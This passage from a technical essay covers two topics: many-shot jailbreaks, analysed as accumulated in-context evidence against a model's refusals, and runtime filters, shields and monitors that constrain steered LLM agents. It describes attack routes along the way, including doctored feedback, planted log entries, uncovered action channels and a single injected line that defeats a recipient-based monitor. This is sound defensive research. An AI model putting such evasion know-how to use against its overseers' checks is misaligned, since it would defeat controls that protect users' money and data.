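log odds = b + γ·N^s,

where b is the prior log odds, N is the number of examples and s is below 1, so later examples count for less. To see how much this matters, set s = 0.5 and choose γ so that even odds still fall at 138 examples. The climb from 10% to 90% then takes about 88 examples instead of 44. A thousandfold cut in the prior odds moves the crossing point to 311 instead of 207. The change in behaviour is less abrupt, and safety training buys more delay than under the simple sum.

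This equation predicted behaviour well. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama 3.1 8B up to 128 examples of questions answered as a character such as a narcissist would answer them, and measured the probability that the model would answer the same way. Across five characters, the equation's predictions for data not used in fitting had a correlation of 0.98 with the model's probabilities. The researchers also added a fixed vector to the model's internal activations, which should shift only b under their theory. The whole learning curve moved sideways, as it would if the prior had changed, and the equation predicted the number of examples at the crossing point with a correlation of 0.97. This is stronger support than a good fit to one curve, because the experiment changed the prior and the evidence separately. However, the main tests used two-way choices and average behaviour, and the models had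 only 7 to 9 billion parameters.

A good fit also doesn't show that the model is doing Bayesian inference. Arora and colleagues compared a Bayesian curve with three others, including a power law, on seven models from 1 to 405 billion parameters. The four curves' average errors were all between 0.160 and 0.168, and most of the differences were not statistically significant. The Bayesian curve predicted best from the first 5% of the data, but this was in small models trained on synthetic text. Arora and colleagues say they have not proved that language models are Bayesian learners.

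There is direct evidence that in-context learning in large language models is not exactly Bayesian. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) gave Llama 2, Mistral, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 a test much like the simulated-future test that Chen and colleagues later ran on variants of DPT. The models failed in some settings, with their predictions drifting over longer runs.

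The order of examples also affects safety behaviour. Dai and Patel gave models 32 harmful and 32 benign examples in several orders. Compliance varied by about 35 percentage points in Gemma, 19 in Llama and 13 in OLMo, with recent examples counting for more. If the models were summing independent evidence, order would make no difference. The Bayesian account therefore describes average behaviour over many shuffled examples, but is less reliable for predicting the effect of a particular history.

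### Content or length?

In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) question whether the examples matter at all. They tested Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 models with contexts of up to 128,000 tokens. To separate the effect of the number of examples from that of context length, they filled the context window with 128, 512 or 2,048 harmful examples. Attack success rates varied much more with context length than with the number of examples. Harmless examples worked about as well as harmful ones, and better in the Llama models, where even meaningless filler text matched or beat the harmful examples.

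If this is right, long contexts weaken the model's refusals whatever they contain, and the model is not learning a harmful pattern from them. The success rate in these experiments often peaked at around 512 to 1,024 tokens, fell, and rose again near the maximum length, whereas both the power law and the Bayesian sum would predict a steady rise.

The result is hard to interpret because every test that varied the content included an instruction encouraging harmful behaviour. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted, although the success rate rose somewhat near the maximum length. The harmful instruction may have pushed the models towards harmful behaviour, as examples do in other experiments, while the filler only weakened the refusal. Kim and colleagues also measured success rates on 50 requests instead of log-probabilities, so they could not detect the early part of the climb,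 where the probability rises a hundredfold but is still close to zero.

Dai and Patel's results suggest otherwise. When they held the number of examples fixed and changed how many were harmful, compliance changed in all four models, though only slightly in GPT-OSS-20B. When they held the number of harmful examples fixed and lengthened the context with benign ones, compliance fell in Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma, did not change significantly in OLMo, and rose very slightly in GPT-OSS-20B. If length were the main cause, compliance should have risen in all four models. Anil and colleagues also found that content mattered. Whether the examples' effect carried over to a kind of harm they did not show depended on which kinds they did show. Kim and colleagues found that topic had little effect, and suggest that the difference may come from their use of public datasets.

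The two sides tested different ranges of context length. Dai and Patel capped each example at 2,000 characters, so 128 examples would total roughly 64,000 tokens at most, while Kim and colleagues saw the sharpest rise near 128,000 tokens. Content could matter more than length until the context becomes extremely long.

Length can also weaken refusals without any examples of bad behaviour. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) measured how often models responded safely to harmful requests that they had to piece together from a long text. For GPT-OSS-20B, the share of safe responses on the simplest such task fell from 89% with no added text to 65% at 64,000 tokens. The same model resisted Dai and Patel's examples, so a model that resists examples may still be affected by length. But when the text stated the request directly, the share of safe responses was still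 92% at 64,000 tokens, so the drop may come from the difficulty of recognising a scattered request rather than a general weakening of refusals.

Both effects can fit into one equation, which is a proposal here and does not come from these papers:

log odds = b(L) + γ·N^s,

where L is the total length of the context and N is the number of examples of the behaviour. On the length account, b rises with L and γ is close to zero. On the evidence account, b is flat and γ is positive. If both are at work, they reinforce each other. In the simple worked example, a long context that raised the prior odds from one in a million to one in a thousand would halve the number of examples needed, from 138 to 69.

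An experiment could separate the effects of context length (L) and the number of examples (N) by first replacing neutral text with examples while holding L fixed, and then adding neutral text while holding N fixed. Dai and Patel came close to the second comparison, but the text they added showed good behaviour, so it was evidence rather than neutral text. The experiment should record log-probabilities and leave out any instruction that favours harm. It should also include a harmless habit, such as answering in rhyme. Examples of rhyming should make the model rhyme, whereas a long context that only weakens refusals should not.

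### What a filter on single messages or actions could see

Existing chatbot filters mostly check small pieces of a conversation. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) describes input guards, which screen what comes in, and output guards, which screen a query together with its response. The analysis below applies the odds account to these filters and does not come from the papers.

If all the examples arrive in one message, a filter that reads the whole message can check them together. Anil and colleagues ran their experiments this way, so a filter could in principle have counted the examples. If each example is openly harmful, a filter can also reject it without tracking the others, even when the examples arrive separately.

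A series of acceptable examples spread over many messages is difficult to filter. Suppose the payments assistant reads a shared log of past payments, and someone adds entries in which a colleague paid a new supplier without asking first. Each entry describes an ordinary payment but adds 0.1 nats of evidence, which raises the odds that the assistant will do the same by about 10%. A filter reading one entry cannot tell whether it is the 3rd or the 130th, although this increase in the odds has a negligible effect on the probability at the 3rd entry and adds more than two percentage points at the 130th.

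A filter that reads proposed actions can detect the effect of accumulated examples only when it shows up in those actions. If the assistant handles one invoice after each new entry, the table above implies about 0.2 unrequested payments by the hundredth entry and about 23 over the next sixty. This estimate ignores the effect of the assistant's own payments on its later behaviour. The record of actions therefore gives almost no warning during most of the build-up.

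The dispute over content and length affects what information a designer should give the filter. The system already has the context's length as a single number, so the length can be part of the current state, like the ledger's running total for the daily cap. A memoryless filter could then apply stricter rules when the context is very long. If the content matters more, the designer needs a running count of examples, and someone has to decide in advance which behaviour to count.

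## What a filter can guarantee whatever the policy becomes

A filter that checks actions one at a time may not detect that false rewards or accumulated examples have changed an agent's policy. It can still provably prevent some harms, whatever the policy becomes. A fixed set of allowed actions A(s) rules out any single forbidden action. With one further condition, the same kind of filter can also rule out harmful states that take many steps to reach.

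### A proof that holds for every policy

Suppose a designer can list, for each state s and action a, every state that might come next. Call this list Next(s, a). The designer also picks a set W of states, none of them harmful, and programs the filter to allow only actions that cannot lead out of W:

A(s) = {a : every state in Next(s, a) belongs to W}.

A(s) must also contain at least one action for every state s in W. If the agent proposes an action outside A(s), the filter executes one from A(s) instead.

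Then a system that starts in W stays in W forever. The proof is by induction. The system is in W at step 0. Suppose it is in a state s in W at step t. The agent draws a proposal from π(a | s, H), where H can be any history. If the proposal is in A(s), the filter executes it. Otherwise the filter executes an action from A(s), which the condition ensures is nonempty. In both cases every possible next state is in W, so the system is in W at step t + 1.

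This proof holds for every proposal, whatever policy produced it. So someone who writes the agent's entire history can influence which member of A(s) the agent picks, but cannot get the system out of W.

For the payments assistant, the condition is easy to meet because doing nothing moves no money and sends no email. Other systems have no such safe default. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a car heading towards a cliff, which has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. Suppose the car moves along a row of cells and can change its speed by at most one cell per step. From a speed of 4, the shortest possible stop covers 3 + 2 + 1 = 6 cells, so with five cells left the car will go over the edge whatever it does. A filter that blocked only moves across the edge would let the car reach this position and would soon have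 no safe action to substitute. Stopping from speed v takes v(v − 1)/2 cells, so if W contains only states with at least that many cells left, the filter makes the car brake in time.

A standard way to find W is to start with all harmless states and delete any state in which every action might lead out of the set. Deleting some states can leave others without a safe action, so the procedure repeats until nothing changes. Alshiekh and colleagues treat this as a game against the environment and call the final set the winning region. The game allows the environment to make its worst move every time, so the guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the environment's responses, as long as they are among those the designer listed.

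Alshiekh and colleagues designed their shields for agents that are still learning by trial and error. Their guarantee holds no matter how slowly the learning converges and requires only mild assumptions about the learning algorithm. An in-context learner is similar because it is still learning after deployment, although their paper does not discuss that case.

### What the proof assumes

The proof holds only if the rule and the model of the environment are correct, the adversary cannot falsify the state readings, and the filter controls every action. Each of these conditions can fail in practice.

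Getting the rule right means that W excludes every harm the designer cares about. This is hard when the rule begins as a sentence in ordinary language, and a filter enforces a mistranslated rule as strictly as a correct one. Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Safe LLM Agents*, reviewed 38 studies of how to specify and enforce safe behaviour in language-model agents. On one benchmark, only 24.8 to 34.2% of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning. This figure is weak evidence about rules that a careful engineer writes by hand, and the reviewers give most of their main findings the lowest grade of certainty.

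The model of the environment can be coarse, provided that Next(s, a) includes everything that can happen. If the designer is unsure, adding extra possibilities keeps the proof valid but makes the filter stricter. *Correct-by-Construction Runtime Enforcement in AI* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2022) surveys what researchers do when they cannot build such a model. One option is a probabilistic shield, which blocks an action if the estimated probability of staying safe is too low. That estimate assumes the environment responds at random with known probabilities. An attacker who chooses the responses need not follow those probabilities, so the shield gives no guarantee against steering. In large environments, computing a verdict for every reachable state can also take too long. For 31 Atari games, one team computed shields that looked only a limited number of steps ahead, which is weaker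 than a guarantee that covers all future steps.

The filter applies its rule to the state it reads. If an attacker can make the ledger show €0 when the assistant has already paid out €900, the filter will correctly apply the rule to the wrong number. This is a serious problem when the filter and the agent read the same history.

Controlling every action means that nothing harmful reaches the world without passing through the filter. Schneider warns in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) that a program may have many ways to send a message, some deep in the system, and that a monitor for messages has to cover them all. The payments assistant might set up a standing order today that pays out tomorrow without a new proposal, or email the bank to ask for a transfer. A filter on the transfer tool alone would miss both. Schneider also requires that the program be unable to alter the monitor or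 its records.

### Monitors, edit automata and shields

Schneider proved that if a monitor watches a program's steps and can stop the program before a violation, it can enforce only safety properties. A safety property is a requirement whose every violation shows up at some finite point in the sequence of actions. The monitor is limited to these properties because it has to judge a run from what has happened so far, and can reject a run only after finitely many steps.

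His example is a ban on sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs two states, "no file read yet" and "file read". It moves from the first to the second when the program reads a file, and it blocks all sending from then on. The assistant's rule about revoked access works the same way.

Some requirements fail Schneider's test because they depend on what would have happened in other possible runs. Whether information flows from one variable to another is one example. Whether an outsider has steered the assistant is another, though Schneider doesn't discuss it, because it depends on how the assistant would have acted with a different history. No single run contains that comparison, so a monitor cannot exactly enforce the rule "outsiders must not influence the assistant's payments". It can enforce a stricter rule that implies the intended one, as Schneider notes for information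 flow. For instance, a filter could carry out exactly the payments that the user scheduled in advance, but then there would be little reason to have the assistant.

A monitor also cannot enforce every safety property. A rule that nobody waits more than 60 seconds for a resource is a safety property, because a violation can be detected as soon as the limit passes, but a monitor cannot stop time from passing. Basin, Jugé and colleagues handle such cases in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (2012) by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce a ban on logins for three time units after a failed attempt by blocking them, but it cannot enforce a rule that every request leads to a delivery within three time units, because that rule is violated by the passage of time, which the monitor can only observe.

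*Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) studies a more powerful kind of monitor, the edit automaton, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. It can hold back a doubtful sequence of actions and release it once the whole sequence turns out to comply, much as a database handles a transaction. This lets it enforce what Ligatti and colleagues call infinite renewal properties, which an infinite run satisfies exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. These include all safety properties and some requirements that something must eventually happen.

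Shields descend from this work on monitors. Alshiekh and colleagues adapted the idea to reinforcement learning, crediting it to an earlier paper by Bloem and others. *On Runtime Enforcement via Suppressions* (2018) describes shields as devices that replace actions and can be built automatically from a safety property. According to *It's Time to Play Safe* (2020), a shield that corrects a system's output must ensure that the resulting behaviour satisfies the rule, and must intervene only when safety would otherwise be in danger. Könighofer and colleagues explain that shields differ from older monitors mainly in when they step in. Older monitors usually wait until the sequence of actions is about to break the rule, which would be too late for the car.

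Designers can run several monitors side by side, and Schneider showed that together they enforce every monitor's rule. *Enforcement of In-Kernel Stateful Security Policies via eBPF* (2026) uses a similar construction inside an operating system. Each clause of a policy has its own small automaton, and the policy is violated whenever any safety automaton reaches its "violated" state. Filters that must substitute a safe action need more care, because two rules can each allow some action even when no action satisfies both. The payments assistant avoids this problem because doing nothing satisfies all three of its rules.

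### Ray's theorem for agents that use tools

Ray applies the theory to agents whose actions cannot be undone. A filter is sound if the executed actions never break the rule, whatever stream of proposals it receives. It is transparent if it changes nothing when the whole stream complies. Theorem 1 covers filters that give a definite verdict and keep a specified kind of record, such as stored values and counters. Such a filter can be both sound and transparent for a rule exactly when the rule is a safety property, at least one sequence of actions satisfies it, and the filter's record is enough to tell which finite sequences still comply.

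One direction of the proof constructs a filter that updates its record after each executed action and blocks any proposal that would put the sequence in violation. The induction above, with the record added to the state, shows that this filter prevents violations for every stream of proposals, including those from a steered agent.

For the other direction, suppose the rule is not a safety property. Then some infinite sequence breaks the rule even though each of its finite beginnings could still be continued into a compliant sequence. If an agent proposes this sequence one action at a time, a transparent filter has to allow every action and therefore fails to enforce the rule. Letting the filter randomise or substitute actions does not solve this problem.

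Ray's paper is a single-author preprint, and Ray credits the classical enforcement results to earlier researchers. The paper's experiments do not test Theorem 1. The theorem assumes that the filter gets exact answers to every question in the rule, including whether an email contains personal data, so it does not apply as it stands to a filter that relies on a fallible judge. The runtime monitors in the studies that Dantas and colleagues reviewed guaranteed much less than the theorem does, covering only single steps or short horizons.

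### Why a filter cannot ensure later confirmation

Suppose the user wants every payment to be followed eventually by a confirmation, and a payment is final once the filter allows it. The user's requirement is not a safety property. If the assistant pays and then does nothing, no finite wait proves a violation, because the confirmation could still come.

Ray uses this rule to show why irreversible actions are hard to filter. The filter must allow or block the payment before anyone can know whether a confirmation will follow. If it allows the payment and no confirmation comes, the rule is broken and the money can't be recovered. If it blocks the payment, it may have interfered with an assistant that would have confirmed in the next step. More computing power would not help, because the filter would still have to decide before the assistant has confirmed or failed to.

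An edit automaton avoids the choice by holding the payment until the confirmation arrives and then releasing both. This works only if the payment can wait. Ligatti and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation for email, where a monitor cannot pretend to send a message, wait for the reply, and then unsend the message if the program misuses the reply.

Ray's version of the rule lets one confirmation cover all earlier payments. If each payment needs its own confirmation, even holding actions back may not be enough. Payments can overlap in the order pay 1, pay 2, confirm 1, pay 3, confirm 2 and so on. Every payment is eventually confirmed, but at least one is always outstanding, so a monitor that waits until all are confirmed would wait forever. Ligatti and colleagues make this point about opening and closing resources, for monitors that must reproduce a compliant sequence exactly. In a real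 payment queue the order might not matter, and the monitor could release each payment when its own confirmation arrives.

Designers can often replace the rule with a safety property. One is "confirm before paying", which a filter can enforce by blocking unconfirmed payments. Another is "make no new payment while an earlier one lacks confirmation", which allows at most one unconfirmed payment at a time, though that payment may never be confirmed. A filter can also enforce a deadline of ten further actions by refusing the tenth unless it is the confirmation, but it can't enforce a deadline of 24 hours because it can't stop time from passing.

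### When two histories look the same

Even for simple safety properties, a memoryless filter can also make errors because it ignores history. Suppose the filter reads the same state s and the agent proposes the same action a after two different histories, H₁ and H₂, but the action breaks the rule only after H₁. The filter's decision depends only on s and a, so it must be the same both times. Allowing the action misses the violation after H₁, while blocking it stops a compliant action after H₂.

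Randomising only divides the error between the two cases. If the filter allows the action with probability p, its miss rate after H₁ is p and its false-block rate after H₂ is 1 − p, so these rates always add up to 1.

The filter can still look accurate on average. Suppose one in a hundred of these proposals has the violating history in ordinary use. A filter that allows them all is right 99% of the time but misses every violation. An attacker who can steer the agent can also make the violating history much more common, so the filter may be less accurate under attack than in ordinary use.

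A better model inside the filter would not help, because the filter's input lacks the information needed to decide. The argument also applies to a history-aware filter whose record is the same after H₁ and H₂. Ray's pairs of identical tool calls are a practical example, since the call alone does not show who gave the instruction.

### Four transfers and one counter

Suppose the user sets a daily cap of €1,000 per recipient, and the developer tries to enforce it with a €300 limit on each transfer. The assistant then proposes four transfers of €300 to the same plumber in one day.

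| Transfer | Total before | Total if allowed | Limit of €300 per transfer | Counter with a cap of €1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €0 | €300 | Allow | Allow |
| 2 | €300 | €600 | Allow | Allow |
| 3 | €600 | €900 | Allow | Allow |
| 4 | €900 | €1,200 | Allow | Block |

The memoryless filter receives the same recipient and amount every time. The first transfer complies and the fourth breaks the cap, so no rule based only on recipient and amount can judge both correctly.

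If the assistant can make any number of transfers, it can eventually exceed the cap under any per-transfer limit above zero. If something else restricts it to 20 transfers a day, lowering the limit to €50 guarantees the cap but also blocks a single honest payment of €300.

One counter per recipient solves the problem. Let spent(k, w) be the amount that the assistant has sent to recipient k on day w. The filter allows a transfer of v euros if

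spent(k, w) + v ≤ 1,000,

and then adds v to the counter. In whole euros, the counter takes 1,001 possible values, which fit in 10 bits. The induction proof applies once the counters are part of the state, with W containing the states in which no counter exceeds 1,000. Doctored feedback, hostile examples and false memories can change what the assistant proposes, but cannot get more than €1,000 a day to any one recipient.

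Ray requires a trusted clock to supply the day, because an assistant that could choose the date could start a new counter with each transfer. The filter also has to add each amount to the day's total at the moment it approves the transfer. Otherwise, if it checks two transfers of €100 at the same time when the total is €900, both pass and the total reaches €1,100. A cap by calendar day also allows €1,000 just before midnight and another €1,000 just after, which may not be what the user intended.

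The guarantee limits the damage but does not stop the steering. An assistant steered by an attacker could still send them €1,000 every day, or €30,000 in 30 days, without breaking the cap. If the attacker has five accounts, the daily loss can reach €5,000. A second counter for all recipients together would limit that too, if the user can name a sensible total.

### Which counter rules a program can analyse

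Before deployment, a developer may want to check that some sequence of actions would trigger a rule, in case a mistake has left the rule empty. For some counter rules, no program can check this reliably.

Ray's Theorem 6 concerns rules with two counters that can go up, go down and be tested for zero. Two such counters are enough to imitate any computer program, so someone could write a rule that is violated exactly when a given program halts. No algorithm can decide for every program whether it halts, so none can decide for every such rule whether it can ever be violated. The filter can still enforce the rule, because at each step it only has to update the counters and check the result.

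Theorem 7 covers a more limited family of rules that a program can analyse. Their counters only go up, and each test compares one counter, possibly with the proposed amount added, to a fixed number. An action that names a recipient may read and change only that recipient's counters. The rules can also use a fixed set of overall counters and simple equality checks, such as whether the person requesting access is the one who logged in. The analysis needs memory that grows only polynomially with the length of the rule, but it can still take a long time in the worst case.

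Two simplifications make this possible. Once a total passes a cap of €1,000, it can never come back down, so the analysis can treat all higher totals as 1,001 and needs only 1,002 values. And if a sequence of actions breaks the cap for one of thousands of recipients, that recipient's transfers alone would break it too, so the analysis can consider a single recipient. Ray also used a program to compare the simplified and exact versions for caps up to three and sequences of up to five actions, and describes this as a regression check rather than a mechanised proof.

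Many ordinary rules belong to this family, including caps per recipient, quotas, logging in before access and sending nothing after the user revokes access. A daily cap belongs to it because each day gets a new counter, so no counter has to go down. A cap on net spending does not, because refunds would lower the total. The rule "pay out no more than came in today" is also outside the family, because it compares two counters, and such comparisons can have the same power as counters that go down. Theorem 7 guarantees nothing about rules outside the family, though they may still be possible to analyse.

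Basin and colleagues studied the related question of whether a monitor can enforce a given policy at all. A program can always decide this for policies that a finite automaton can check, but not always for context-free policies, a wider class that includes rules about nested pairs, such as matching brackets.

### Sorting harms by what reveals them

The theory suggests sorting harms by the information that a filter would need to stop them.

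| Where the harm shows | Examples for the payments assistant | What a filter can do |
|---|---|---|
| In the proposed action and current state | A transfer above the limit; a payment to someone not on the approved list | A memoryless filter can stop it under every policy |
| In a finite record of past actions | Four transfers that together break the daily cap; an email after the user has revoked access | A filter with the right record can stop it under every policy |
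| In meaning or intent | An email that reveals personal data in a paraphrase; a permitted payment that serves an outsider | The filter needs a judge, or evidence from outside the actions |

The guarantees in the first two rows depend on the four premises, and they apply only when the harm requires an action that the filter can block. Harm from a confirmation that never comes or a deadline that passes does not meet this condition, even with a perfect record.

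Designers can move some harms up the table by having the filter keep a record of past actions. The ledger's running total does this for payments that exceed the daily cap, and a record of new recipients would do it for the assistant that sends €499 to someone new every morning. Filters that examine whole trajectories apply the same idea to longer and less obvious patterns.

Meaning and intent are harder to record. Two assistants can make the same €90 payment to the same supplier after the same earlier payments, one because its user needed the goods and the other because somebody had doctored its feedback. Even a filter with a perfect record of actions receives identical inputs in both cases, so it must treat the payments alike. The designer could require the user to approve each new supplier through a separate app that the assistant can't access. The filter could then check exactly for that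 approval, but a user who believes the assistant's false description of the supplier may still approve it.

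## Filters and monitors that read the whole sequence of actions

A filter that keeps a record of the run can treat the same proposal differently after different histories, which a memoryless filter provably cannot do. The counter for the daily cap is a small example. Catching other harms requires a richer record, such as where a piece of data came from or when the user last gave consent. Some designers write fixed rules for checking these records, while others use past runs to estimate how likely the current one is to end badly.

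### Labels that follow the data

*Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter for agents that type commands into a computer's terminal. Even a short script can open files and contact the network in ways that are hard to predict from its text, so Tether runs each command in a temporary layer over the file system, traces what the command does, and holds back its network requests. It translates the trace into eleven kinds of action, such as reading, copying and uploading. If the rules allow every action, Tether makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise it discards both.

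Between commands, Tether keeps a label σ(r) for every file or network address r, a label T for everything that has entered the agent's context, and the agent's privilege level. With just two labels, where Public ranks below Sensitive, the main updates are:

- When the agent reads r, T becomes max(T, σ(r)).
- When the agent writes to r, σ(r) becomes max(σ(r), T).
- When a command copies r to d, σ(d) becomes σ(r), or the label of d's folder if that is stricter.

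In Sistla and colleagues' example, a company's inventory is labeled Sensitive, a status report is labeled Public, and a rule lets the agent upload only Public files to an outside site. The agent uploads the report, and Tether allows it. The agent then copies the inventory over the report, which Tether also allows, but the report's label becomes Sensitive. When the agent repeats the exact upload command, Tether blocks it. Copying the inventory through ten temporary files first would not prevent the block, because each copy keeps the Sensitive label.

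The labels also make proofs possible. Suppose the rules should keep Secret data out of the agent's context. Only two of the eleven actions, reading a file and receiving data from the network, can raise T, and the rules block both when the source is Secret. If T is below Secret after n actions, the next allowed action can only add a label below Secret, so T is still below Secret after n + 1. This is the same kind of induction that works for shields, and it covers runs of any length by any agent, steered or not. Sistla and colleagues proved seven such invariants for a set of 24 rules. They drafted the proofs with a language model and checked them in Lean 4, a programming language that can verify proofs.

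Tether can also label material as Trusted or Untrusted, and one of these invariants blocks every attempt to gain administrator rights once the agent has read anything Untrusted. This stops a steered agent from gaining those rights, and Tether doesn't have to determine whether the material changed the agent's policy, because the rule applies either way. A similar rule could stop the payments assistant from paying new suppliers after it has read an outsider's email. But invoices usually arrive by email, and nothing in these rules ever lowers T, so the assistant would soon be unable to pay any new supplier. Sistla and colleagues left out operations that lower a label because their rules did not need them. They say such operations would be easy to add, though somebody would still have to decide when lowering a label is safe.

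The team replayed recorded runs from two benchmarks in which coding agents sometimes pursue a harmful side task. Tether blocked all 344 attacks whose actions it could trace, but it also blocked at least one action in 74 of 1,590 harmless runs (4.7%). Claude Code's Auto Mode, in which a language model reviews commands, caught 91.6% of the same attacks and interrupted 9.7% of the harmless runs. When Auto Mode had Tether's rules in writing, it caught 89.2% of the attacks and interrupted 3.5% of the harmless runs.

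The 100% figure excludes attacks that used background processes or databases, which Tether can block outright but cannot follow in detail. It also excludes attacks that depend on the meaning of what the agent writes, such as malicious code in a file it is allowed to edit. About 28% of the runs in one benchmark and 22% in the other required a judgement about content. The team refined the rules by testing them on benchmark runs, so Tether could perform worse on unfamiliar tasks. The proofs also assume that Tether translates commands correctly, which early versions did not always do. In a test on only ten tasks, a hostile agent succeeded in 40% of trials before repairs brought this down to zero.

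### A rule with a time limit

Labels record where data has been, but some rules depend on when something happened. Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, write such rules in metric first-order temporal logic. "Metric" means that a rule can contain time limits, and "first-order" means that it can refer to particular files or people through variables. For example, an agent may export a file o only if the user consented to the export of o within the past 24 hours. Written as the condition for a violation, this is

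export(o) ∧ ¬ONCE[0,24] consent(o).

ONCE[0,24] means "at some time between 0 and 24 hours ago". Kekatos and colleagues ran the rule through MonPoly, an existing monitoring program, on a short log they had written themselves.

| Hour | Event | Time since last consent | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | User consents | – | – |
| 12 | Agent exports the file | 12 hours | Complies |
| 48 | Agent exports the file | 48 hours | Violation |
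| 50 | User consents again | – | – |
| 60 | Agent exports the file | 10 hours | Complies |

The three exports differ only in the time since the last consent, which is what makes one of them a violation. To apply this rule, a monitor needs to store only the time of the latest consent for each file. A filter can also enforce the rule by refusing the export at hour 48.

### Rules tested on recorded attacks

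Kekatos and colleagues then applied temporal rules to runs that other researchers had recorded. They took 6,680 attacked runs by GPT-4o and 123 runs without an attack from AgentDojo, a benchmark in which planted instructions are meant to divert agents from office, travel and banking tasks. The attack had succeeded in 1,931 of the attacked runs. From STAC, they took 483 chains of tool calls that look harmless individually but end in a harmful step. Because the team only replayed the records, the results show when a rule would have raised an alarm, but not how an agent would have reacted to a block.

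The initial set had five general rules, each requiring approval before a risky kind of action: deleting things, disabling protection, moving money, sending data out, or operating a device. These rules flagged 70.1% of the successful AgentDojo attacks and 71.8% of the STAC chains, but also 29.3% of the runs without an attack. In just over half of the successful AgentDojo attacks, the first alarm came before the final harmful call, with a median lead of one call.

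We can learn little from these figures about the value of history, because the AgentDojo runs contain no approvals. The user writes only one message, at the start, so every risky action breaks its rule, and a filter that flagged risky tools by name would do just as well. In the banking tasks, where legitimate work also involves moving money, the general rules flagged 97.4% of successful attacks and 79.2% of harmless runs. STAC allows further user messages, but the user approved something before the harmful step in only 0.6% of chains. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service conversations without attacks, the user gave approval before a change in 52.5% of runs. A fair test of approval rules would need conversations like τ-bench's with attacks added.

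History made a difference when the rule used information that the records did contain. For the banking tasks, Kekatos and colleagues wrote a rule that flags a transfer only if the recipient does not appear in earlier account data. Compared with flagging every transfer, this rule reduced alarms on harmless runs from 44% to 24%, but it also reduced detection from 79.2% to 70.0%. The alarm rates come from only 25 harmless runs by GPT-4o, but across 700 runs by all the models in the benchmark, the rule removed 75 false alarms and added none. A similar rule for emails to unknown recipients made a smaller difference.

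Even the better rule would raise mostly false alarms if attacks were rare. If one run in a hundred contained a successful attack, then in 10,000 runs the recipient rule would flag 70 of the 100 attacks and about 2,380 of the 9,900 harmless runs. Only about 3% of its alarms would be correct, compared with about 2% for the rule that flags every transfer. Kekatos and colleagues recommend their general rules for choosing runs that a person should review, not for blocking actions automatically.

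The recipient rule also has a weakness that the general rules lack, because it accepts recipients that appear in the record, and an attacker can write to parts of the record. When the team added a single line to each flagged run, the recipient rule stopped flagging 94% of the banking runs, and the email rule stopped flagging 99% of its runs. No agent was running, so this tested the line's effect only on the monitor. The team then changed the rules to accept a name only if it was returned by a lookup the agent had actually made. The planted lines then had no effect, and the rules' detection and false alarms on the original runs did not change.

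A developer who tested only on untampered records would therefore have seen no difference between the weak rule and the strong one. The repair does not help if the attacker can forge a lookup or control the tool that answers it.

### Forecasting a violation

Fixed rules identify a violation when it happens, which can be too late to do much about it. In *ProbGuard*, Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2026) try to warn earlier by estimating where a run is heading. They reduce each situation to the answers to a few yes-or-no questions, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is an abstract state. They count how often the agent moves from one state to another in recorded runs and turn the counts into probabilities. In one household task, the agent moved from "stove off, in the kitchen" to "stove on, in the kitchen" on 31 of 184 occasions,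 or 17%. They add one to the count of every move that makes sense, so that a possible move doesn't get a probability of zero just because it never occurred in the sample.

The result is a Markov chain, a model in which the next state depends only on the current one. ProbGuard uses it to compute the probability that the run will never reach an unsafe state, and intervenes when that probability falls below a threshold θ.

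A made-up chain for the payments assistant shows the calculation. Suppose the assistant has read a customer's personal data but sent nothing. At each step it finishes the task safely with probability 0.2, emails the data to someone unapproved with probability 0.1, and otherwise stays in the same state. The probability x of an eventual leak satisfies

x = 0.1 + 0.7x,

so x = 1/3, and the probability of staying safe is 2/3. With θ = 0.5 the monitor does nothing, but with θ = 0.7 it intervenes as soon as the assistant reads the data.

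Wang and colleagues tested this on a household agent driven by GPT-4o-mini, with 30 recorded runs per task. Without a monitor, the agent behaved unsafely in 40.6% of cases and completed 59.4% of tasks. Stopping the agent whenever the predicted probability of safety fell below 0.9 reduced unsafe behaviour to 2.6%, but completion dropped to 10.4%. Warning the agent at the same threshold and letting it choose again reduced unsafe behaviour to 14.1%, with 47.7% completion. ProbGuard used 12% fewer tokens than the baseline, a filter with hand-written rules called AgentSpec, but Wang and colleagues give no unsafe rate for AgentSpec.

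ProbGuard was also tested on a simulated self-driving car, which does not use a language model. At θ = 0.3, it raised no false alarms on safe drives and warned of all seven violations between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, though 0.01 seconds is too short to be useful. Stricter thresholds gave up to 38.66 seconds of warning, but the false-alarm rate rose to 75% at θ = 0.5 and 100% at θ = 0.7. Early warnings are uninformative when the monitor also flags every safe drive. An older monitor, REDriver, mostly gave less warning, but the comparison is loose because its thresholds use a different scale and there are no false-alarm rates for it.

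*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) forecasts leaks and similar violations by agents that use office and programming tools. Its monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, the most powerful tool it has used, and whether its actions can be undone. Fixed rules use these to assign the run one of five risk levels (safe, mild, elevated, critical or violated). The violated level is absorbing, meaning a run cannot leave it, because nobody can take back a leak.

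If P is the table of probabilities for moving between levels, the probability of a violation within h steps from level i is the entry of P^h in row i and the "violated" column. From the mild level, a run has a 13% chance of reaching a violation at the next step. The chance rises to about 24% within two steps, because the run may also stay mild or become elevated before reaching a violation, and to 46% within five. Dhodapkar and Pishori fitted a separate table for each of four kinds of task. The five-step probability from the mild level was 85% in research and communication tasks, while in system administration and debugging it was below 5% from every level.

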